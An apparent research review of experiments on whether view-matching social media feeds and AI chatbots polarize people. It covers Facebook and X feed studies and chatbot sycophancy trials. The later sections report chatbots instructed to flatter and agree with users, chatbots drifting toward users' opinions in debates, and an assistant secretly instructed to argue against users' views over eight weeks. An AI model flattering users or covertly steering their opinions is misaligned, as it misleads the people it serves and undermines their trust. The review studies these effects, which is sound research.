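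Other evidence supports neutrality more strongly. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated centrist headlines the most credible and the other side's headlines the least. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) observed people's choices in a working news app that let them change how opinionated or complex an article was without changing the event it covered. Most users consistently chose less opinionated, more factual news, although a significant fraction wanted news that matched their politics.

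These results make it unlikely that most people insist on answers that agree with them. Balanced answers seem to lower approval slightly on some measures and not at all on others. The averages could still hide a minority who strongly prefer agreement, like the small group of partisans in Guess's browsing data, and these users may discuss politics with an assistant the most.

People may also be more open to the other side when a machine presents it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) made partisans choose between talking to the other side and an unpleasant task, reflecting on death. Partisans were more willing to talk to an AI representing the other party than to a human from it.

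### Why people return to chatbots that agree

Studies of sycophancy seem to contradict this. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2026 paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the same models again. The paper calls this a "perverse incentive" for developers to keep models sycophantic. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) adds that users give higher ratings to conversations with moderate to high potential to move them toward false beliefs or actions that conflict with their own values.

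Much of the conflict may arise because people were judging different things. Being told that you handled a quarrel well is more personal than reading a balanced summary of tax policy. People in the political surveys also rated answers to questions they had not asked. If Ana has just explained why she supports a wealth tax, a balanced reply may feel like a rebuff, though the same text would not in a survey.

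Hall makes a claim that is closer to the political case. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he mentions research suggesting that people would rather talk to a chatbot tailored to their own politics but end up knowing less as a result. He does not name the study or say how it measured knowledge, so the claim is a reason to test for this harm, but it does not show how large the harm is.

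The best-documented result on knowledge is about chatbots in general. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. The UK's AI Security Institute, which carried out the study, reports little evidence that chatbots make people less informed. The study didn't test whether people learn less from a chatbot built to share their politics, which could be true even if chatbots teach them a good deal.

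### Choosing in the moment and on reflection

Hall suggests that people may sincerely want neutral answers and still enjoy a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. If so, a developer has to decide which of these counts as the user's preference. Clicks, ratings and return visits show a momentary preference, which is what someone chooses on the spot. A considered preference is what they would choose after thinking about it, knowing the alternatives.

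The argument for relying on momentary choices is that they show what people actually do. Saying that you want balanced news is easy and sounds respectable, while reading it takes effort. A developer who overrides users' behavior because of their survey answers could end up imposing its own idea of a good citizen. The research that Hart and colleagues pooled gives some support to the idea that people try to look more balanced than they are. The preference for congenial information was 0.45 SD when people's views were anonymous and 0.32 SD when they weren't, but the difference almost vanished after adjustment for other features of the studies.

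The main counterargument is that habits and defaults shape momentary choices. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025) tested this on Facebook with a simple interface that prompted users to actively choose which news pages to follow. Their choices became less slanted and closer to their stated preferences, and the change persisted. Users may have taken the prompt as a hint that balance was the proper choice, but it also affected what they read outside Facebook, which politeness toward a researcher would not easily explain. So at least some users did want the less slanted news they said they preferred.

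Even on reflection, though, people don't always prefer balance. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter posts by users' own ratings, much of the material from the other side disappeared. Ana might also decide, after careful thought, that she wants an assistant to help her argue for higher taxes without repeatedly reminding her of the objections.

Ana's momentary choices are a good enough guide to the style she prefers, because she can see whether she likes bullet points, but they are a poor guide on contested questions, because she can't see what an answer leaves out. Her returning to an assistant that agrees with her shows that she likes its answers, not that she would reject balanced ones. A fairer test would be to show her both kinds of answer, explain how they differ, and ask which she wants from then on. She should also be able to change her mind later, and to choose differently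 when she is writing a flyer and when she is deciding how to vote.

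## Whether congenial content changes attitudes

People with strong views seek out congenial content, so their consuming more of it doesn't show that it polarized them. To test whether it does, researchers have to change what randomly chosen people see and leave a comparison group alone. Several teams have now done this with real feeds, some with tens of thousands of users.

### Cutting congenial content on Facebook

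The most direct test took place during the 2020 US presidential election. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues from academia and Meta recruited 23,377 Facebook users. From September 24 to December 23, Facebook moved all posts by like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a random half of these users. This included nonpolitical posts such as holiday photos, since even these can remind people which side the poster is on.

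The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, or from about 143 posts a day to 92. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources without a clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. Users also saw slightly less uncivil content (2.81% of posts, compared with 3.15%) and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. They included affective polarization, ideological extremity, views on issues and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Nyhan and colleagues also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as very conservative users or those with the most like-minded feeds, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

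The change was smaller than "a third less congenial content" may suggest. Only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If politics made up the same share of the 51 like-minded posts that disappeared each day, users lost three or four political posts. Their friends, television and other websites stayed the same. They also reacted to a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

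For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in congenial content. They warn that adding such content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them. An assistant that began matching its answers to Ana's views would be adding congenial content, so this experiment is weaker evidence about how the assistant would affect her than its size suggests.

### Feeds without ranking or reshares

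Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made a broader change during the same election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Over three months, their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

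This null result is harder to interpret than Nyhan's because the new feed changed several things at once. If untrustworthy posts make people more hostile and civil posts make them less so, the two effects could cancel out.

Guess also led *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about current events afterward, but their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change.

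The same collaboration published another null result in July 2026. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably change users' beliefs. Most users had rarely seen such sources, so there was little to remove.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta changed one of the two feeds being compared. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy news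 fell by about 24% while the changes were in place.

Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which could suggest that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from misinformation. A rough correction shows how much of that gap the emergency changes might explain:

- Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100. The ranked feed's share is then 59.1.
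- Without a 24% drop, the ranked feed's share would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78.
- The ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

The correction is probably too large, because the drop began on November 3 and overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment. It is also imprecise, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated misinformation reports.

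Guess and colleagues partly answered this criticism in the original paper, where they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have changed the results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat is not enough, because the comparison feed changed during the study and readers had no way of knowing.

Their criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes made the two feeds differ more in how much misinformation they showed, so they don't easily explain why users' attitudes stayed the same. They could matter if the chronological feed's greater civility and its extra misinformation had opposite effects that canceled out. Under ordinary ranking, the gap in misinformation would have been smaller and would have offset less of the benefit of civility. Both groups in Nyhan's experiment had ranked feeds, so the changes probably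 affected both.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't check what a platform does during a study. The academics in the Meta collaboration controlled the analysis, took no payment from the company and could publish whatever they found, but these safeguards don't cover changes to the comparison feed. Bagchi and colleagues note that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

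### More partisan videos on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos, so that they could control the recommendations (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they varied how balanced or partisan the recommendations were. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect.

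Because these experiments added partisan content, they partly fill the gap that Nyhan and colleagues left. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the final survey, according to Penn's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The result is good evidence that a single session in a filter bubble does not radicalize people, but weak evidence about what a year of such sessions would do. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also warned that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

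### What a null result rules out

Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings on the chronological feed "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves*, 2023). How reassuring this is depends on the bounds of the confidence interval.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the site for the six weeks before election day, and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The estimated effect on affective polarization was −0.031 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.062 to 0.000.

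The largest reduction within that interval is 0.062 SD. To give a sense of scale, the researchers cite an estimate that affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Therefore

0.062 / 0.021 ≈ 3 years of growth

The result is consistent with the extra five weeks off Facebook having no effect or reversing about three years of rising hostility, but not with reversing ten years or making people noticeably more hostile. The evidence for little or no effect on issue polarization is stronger, because the interval excludes effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

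The first result counts as null because it fell well short of Allcott and colleagues' threshold after the correction for multiple tests that they had committed to in advance. Taken alone, it would count as statistically significant (p = 0.049), with an interval that barely touches zero. But they tested eight main outcomes, and if none of them had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

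Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight of their outcomes. That limit comes from their least precise measure, which covers candidates and vote choice. For affective polarization, their sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD. But both figures apply to cutting congenial content by one-third. If effects grew in proportion to the cut, both figures would triple for removing all congenial content.

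Averages can also hide large changes in a few users. If 5% of users shifted their attitudes by 0.5 SD and everyone else stayed the same, the average would shift by only 0.025 SD. Checking subgroups helps only if researchers can tell in advance who the 5% are.

### Changing how hostile a feed is

Some experiments did change how people felt about the other party, but most of them altered something other than how much of the feed participants agreed with. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Science*) targeted hostile political posts on X. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts with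 at least four. At the start, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The team ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in all. In one, they moved flagged posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, they added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. After a week, the researchers asked participants how warmly they felt toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

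| Change to the feed | Warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts from the user's own side | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each interval only just excludes zero, so the true effects could be twice as large as the estimates or close to zero. The two experiments moved feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions, which makes a fluke less likely. In addition, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people who don't know what has changed can't easily give the answers they think the researchers want.

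The posts in the second experiment were both congenial and hostile. Nyhan's experiment removed congenial posts of every kind and barely changed the amount of incivility. Comparing the two suggests that contempt for the other side affects feelings more than agreement does, although the experiments ran on different platforms in different years.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They ran five alternative ranking systems on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025, with a control group that kept normal feeds. One system moved compassionate and curious posts up. A second did the same and moved insults and outrage down. The other three inserted posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, posts likely to appeal to both sides, or news from 95 credible outlets with varied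 politics.

Taken together, the five systems reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they rated their own party less warmly. The largest reductions came from the system that demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD). The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, even from the added news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences overall.

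Stray and colleagues report a reduction of 0.027 SD, while Allcott and colleagues report no significant effect, with an estimate of 0.031 SD. The indexes and treatments differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest effects of about the same size, which sorting the studies into "worked" and "didn't work" would obscure.

Another weakness of Stray's results, not apparent from the headline sample size, is that most participants dropped out. About 16,800 people answered the first survey, 5,700 answered the one before the election and 3,739 answered the last. People dropped out at similar rates under the different ranking systems, which protects the comparison between groups, but those who stayed for six months may be unusually patient with surveys or interested in politics.

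### Adding the other side's news

If congenial content polarizes people, opposing content might do the reverse. In a 2021 study, Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets that opposed their views. According to Stray and colleagues, this reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 SD, or just under one point on a 100-point scale.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN. Allcott and colleagues report that after a month, the viewers trusted Fox less. This may be because CNN showed them what Fox left out. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues found that people who had left Facebook came to trust political information on it slightly less.

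Opposing content can also backfire. In a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Twitter users followed an account that reposted messages from the other political side. Some users, most clearly Republicans, moved further from that side's views. Piccardi and colleagues cite the mixed results of such experiments as a reason to study what posts contain as well as which side they come from.

Differences between the treatments could explain the conflicting results. Levy's participants subscribed to news outlets, while Bail's received a stream of messages from political opponents, which may have felt more like being lectured. Ben would experience a news report on what a business tax would pay for differently from a union leader's attack on business owners, though an audit could count both as exposure to the left.

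### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The clearest change in policy views comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

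Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on views on policy and current events (0.02 SD, not significant). Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

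A plausible explanation for the difference is whom people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and users who had switched it on began following such accounts. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that if these users had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than if they had never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed such accounts, so switching it off left much of its influence in place.

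This weakens the usual reading of the Meta null results. Guess and colleagues switched off an algorithm that many people had used for years, so their study couldn't measure its earlier effects on them. A study that turned off ChatGPT's memory for a month and found no change in Ana's opinions would have the same limitation.

The explanation is uncertain. The effects come from about 1,200 people who had actively chosen the chronological feed, and such people may react differently to new content. This group was older and better educated than the other participants, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results, but it could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

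This is also not a clean test of personalization, because X's algorithm slanted the feed in the same direction for everyone. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. Mainly Republicans and independents changed their views, while Democrats hardly changed theirs, though the sample is too small to be sure of that difference. If the difference is real, the slanted feed was most persuasive to people who were already receptive to its slant, which would push the parties' policy views apart even without tailoring.

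### What these experiments could miss

Most of the treatments lasted between a week and three months, and the limited evidence on whether effects build up over time suggests that they level off. Piccardi's feeds changed feelings toward the other party by about 2 points in a week, and Stray's changed the gap between the parties by 1.5 points over several months. If effects accumulated steadily, the second number should have been many times larger. But the treatments differed, and neither study followed people for years. Effects could still build up when a treatment changes whom people follow, because each new account brings in more of the same content.

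The timing of an experiment may matter more than its length. In an earlier experiment before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. Allcott and colleagues could rule out an effect of that size in 2020. They suggest that people were getting so much political information from other sources during the 2020 presidential race that leaving Facebook made little difference. Many voters had also made up their minds about Donald Trump years earlier. Opinions about an unfamiliar question, such as how to regulate a new technology, might be easier to change, but none of the large feed experiments focused on such a question.

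All the participants lived in the United States, where two parties organize most political disagreement, and all had agreed to be studied. Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million Facebook users and ended up with a sample of 19,857, or about 1 in 500. They adjusted the sample to match Facebook users in party, race, education and activity, but they could not adjust for the traits that make someone willing to give up Facebook for $150.

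The hardest effects to detect are those that arise only when everyone gets the treatment. An experiment compares treated and untreated people living in the same society, so it misses effects that both groups share. Suppose that ranking by engagement rewards angry politicians, who then become angrier in speeches and on television. Users with a chronological feed would hear those speeches too. The experiment would find no difference between the groups even if the algorithm had made both more hostile.

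Stray and colleagues expect their ranking systems to have larger effects if a platform applied them to everyone, because less polarized users would share less polarizing material and creators would have a reason to produce more constructive posts. Allcott and colleagues say only that Facebook's disappearance could change how people get information and what news outlets cover, without predicting the direction. Neither team's design could test these possibilities.

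### Which outcomes moved

| Outcome | Treatments that changed it | Treatments with no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the news | Leaving Facebook (down 0.10 SD); removing reshares (down) | Chronological feed; adding news posts |
| Feelings toward the parties | Fewer or more hostile posts on X (about 2 points of 100); Stray's ranking systems (1.5 points); subscribing to opposing news (about 1 point) | Fewer congenial posts; chronological feeds; switching X's algorithm on or off; leaving Facebook |
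| Policy views | Switching X's algorithm on (0.12 SD to the right) | Fewer congenial posts; chronological feeds; leaving Facebook; more partisan YouTube recommendations |

People knew less when they saw less news of any kind. Leaving Facebook made users worse at recognizing real news events. It may also have made them slightly less likely to believe false stories, but this second result did not survive correction for multiple tests. The same information source may therefore both inform and misinform a person.

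Users' feelings about the other side changed when a feed contained more or less contempt for it, or included a more respectable version of it. Their policy views changed when a feed consistently leaned one way and they began following its sources themselves. Changing only how much content users agreed with had little effect, at least in the range researchers have tested.

An assistant's tailored answers would not exactly match any of these treatments. An answer that politely leaves out the best argument against Ana's view contains no contempt, so the experiments with hostile posts give little reason to expect it to make her dislike Ben. But she would have asked for the answer, whereas people scrolled past most of the posts in these experiments.

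## What view-matched conversations with AI do to people

The experiments with feeds are only indirect evidence about assistants, but several teams have tested chatbots directly. They usually instructed a chatbot to take the user's side and measured the user's opinions before and after the conversation. The results vary with how one-sided the chatbot was and what the researchers compared it to.

### An early test with a search assistant

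In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran two experiments with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Participants researched a policy question and then wrote a short essay on it. The questions were about universal health care, student debt, and federal money for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

In the first experiment, 115 Americans used either an ordinary search page or a neutral chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced set of documents. The percentage of a person's queries that leaned toward their existing view exceeded the percentage that leaned against it by an average of 1.5 points on the search page and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. Chatbot users also showed a stronger preference for a new article on their own side over one on the other side. But their opinions didn't shift detectably, and their essays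 were no more one-sided. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations (SD) or more.

The second experiment compared chatbots that agreed with the user, stayed balanced or opposed the user, with 223 people in all.

| Average outcome | Agreeing | Balanced | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's view minus queries against it (percentage points) | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
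| Essay sentences for the user's view minus sentences against it (percentage points) | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Movement further in the direction of the initial view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The clearest effect here was that agreeable answers led people to ask more one-sided questions next. One-sided questions also produce one-sided answers, as the experiments on narrow searches found. If Ana's assistant opens with the case for a wealth tax, she may ask it to expand on that case and never get to the objections.

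The evidence that opinions moved is weaker. The difference between the agreeing and balanced chatbots fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers also reused chatbot users from the first experiment as the balanced group, so assignment to the two chatbots was not fully random. Participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased toward them than the balanced one.

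### Chatbots told to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments, with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A comparison group talked about dogs and cats.

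*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with people made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made them 4.04 points more certain. A chatbot that challenged people made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The gap between the two is about 5 points, so presenting it as the effect of agreement would nearly double that effect. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

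The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and health care. The third separated the effect of praising the user's view from the effect of supplying facts that support it. When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to the agreeing version ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the disagreeing one. When the chatbots gave no facts, there was no such difference. Praise mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. So a reply that calls Ana's position thoughtful and then lays out both sides would probably shift her opinion less than a dry reply that lists only the arguments for a wealth tax.

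Tone may matter more on unfamiliar subjects. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Biased information had a strong effect, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect of its own.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a result that conflicts with Rathje's. Its 1,968 participants talked with GPT-4 about subjects such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The model had instructions to strengthen the person's view in some conversations and to weaken it in others. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, while the strengthening ones had no detectable effect.

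The two studies used different models, issues and instructions, any of which could explain the conflict. The effect of agreement may also be too small to appear in every study. If the 1,968 people were split evenly, each group had about 650, which could easily be too few to detect a change of two or three points. Opposing a person's view had an effect in both studies. It is less certain that agreeing has one, and if it does, the effect of one conversation is a few points out of 100.

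### Biased advice compared with no advice

Without an assistant, Ana might have thought about the question alone, and her own reasoning may be more one-sided than a sycophantic answer. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Most of the decisions were standard economics problems, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger, but some were about whether to support public policies.

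Each participant read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreement entrenches people, talking to a chatbot should widen that gap.

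The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would leave two groups about 24.5 points apart instead of 30. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less than the ordinary one, but its users ended up no further apart than people who received no advice. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD.

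These results are good evidence that a moderately biased answer can be better than none. They are weaker evidence about partisan issues, because people are less likely to have long-held positions on how to split money with a stranger. People may have already heard the main opposing arguments on an issue like gun control, so a chatbot that mentions them adds less. The comparison with no advice also doesn't fit every user. If Ana would otherwise have read a newspaper or asked a balanced assistant, the sycophantic answer could still leave her with a more one-sided picture.

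### Why discounting matters

A short calculation shows how the same biased evidence can mislead one person and leave another unaffected. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that a wealth tax would raise as much money as its supporters predict. She asks for evidence, and the assistant describes three studies that support the prediction. A randomly chosen study has a 60% chance of supporting the prediction if the prediction is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong.

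If Ana treats the three studies as a random and independent sample, each one should multiply her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5:

- Her starting odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.
- After three studies, they are 1.5 × 1.5³ ≈ 5.1.
- Odds of 5.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 84%.

But if the assistant chose the studies because they fit her view, and could have found three such studies whichever prediction was right, they aren't evidence for either prediction, and she should still be at 60%. She is 24 points more confident only because she doesn't know how the assistant chose the studies.

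In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths similarly explain how agreement can raise confidence without bringing people closer to the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more optimistic model, in which users expect the bias and correct for it, so only unexpected sycophancy distorts their choices. Consistent with this model, people who used AI at least weekly converged more after talking to the chatbot than people who used it less often.

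Users probably don't correct for the bias as well on political questions, because they have no reason to discount a slant they don't notice. Rathje's participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased.

### Liking a chatbot and changing one's mind

People trust chatbots that agree with them, but these chatbots don't necessarily change their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain talk to GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five subjects, including higher taxes on the rich. They randomly assigned the chatbot's side, so it agreed with some participants and disagreed with others.

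Participants rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. An obvious reason is that a chatbot arguing for higher taxes has more room to move someone who opposes them than someone who already supports them. Few participants were at the end of the opinion scale, however, so most could still have become more extreme.

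Part of the pattern would appear even if the chatbots had no influence. People who happen to answer unusually strongly the first time tend to answer more moderately the second time, which looks like movement toward a chatbot that disagrees with them and away from one that agrees. Eder and colleagues had no control group that discussed another topic, so they can't tell how much of the pattern is drift and how much is persuasion. But on average, people moved about 0.2 points on a five-point scale toward the chatbot's position. Drift can't easily explain that, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's side at random.

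Agreement can also reduce trust. In a smaller experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered trust in it.

An assistant that starts by arguing against a user may not keep doing so. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans for a study on everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group debated a standard GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten minutes, another debated a version that had details of their background and opinions, and a third only read an opposing statement. Both chatbots began on the opposite side from the user.

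The debates did not change people's opinions statistically significantly more than reading the statement did. The chatbots' positions shifted much more. The gap between chatbot and user shrank by about half, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the user's view. Participants noticed that the chatbots shifted but underestimated how much. Someone who sees an assistant move toward her view in a debate could conclude that her arguments were strong, when it would have done the same for another user.

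Jiang and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that personalization amplified the movement of both the chatbot and the people talking to it. The personalized chatbot moved 1.48 points on a five-point scale and the standard one 1.19. With about 80 conversations in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.05 to 0.62, which includes zero. People moved 0.93 points with the personalized chatbot and 0.87 with the standard one, an even smaller difference.

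### When the chatbot has a side of its own

In persuasion research, the chatbot promotes a position and may use what it knows about a person to do so. Openly persuasive chatbots can be effective. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

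Personal information seems to add little to how persuasive AI models are. Akbulut and colleagues summarize a 2025 study of political persuasion in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's demographic details or initial attitudes, and also trained models to personalize their arguments. These methods had small effects compared with the choice of model, its training and the rhetorical strategy in its instructions.

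An experiment by Salvi and colleagues seems to contradict this. GPT-4 was given demographic information about the people it debated. Eder and colleagues report that it increased agreement much more than human opponents did, with an advantage of 81.7%, and that the personal information significantly improved its performance. But the 81.7% figure compares personalized GPT-4 with humans, so it also reflects GPT-4's general debating skill. Hackenburg's study covered far more people and models, so it is the better guide to how much personalization typically helps.

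On this evidence, an assistant that tries only to please Ana probably can't use her age, job and politics to write an argument she finds irresistible. The greater risk is that it uses this information to choose which arguments she sees, since it was the one-sided facts that made attitudes more extreme in Rathje's third experiment.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In nearly all of these experiments, participants discuss politics for pay in a single sitting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other standard features, and gave voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

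For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

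| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude toward the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support in an imagined vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The vote figures look more dramatic than the attitude figures because Velez and colleagues counted "neutral" as a vote against the payment. Someone who moved one step, from "neutral" to "support", counted as changing their vote.

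One reason for the small effect is that the covert argument rarely reached anyone. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

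0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation against 212 in the open one. Timing probably contributed too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people had encountered the covert argument days or weeks earlier. In a side experiment with a chatbot that presented social media favorably, the effect on attitudes fell by about 40% in three weeks, from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD.

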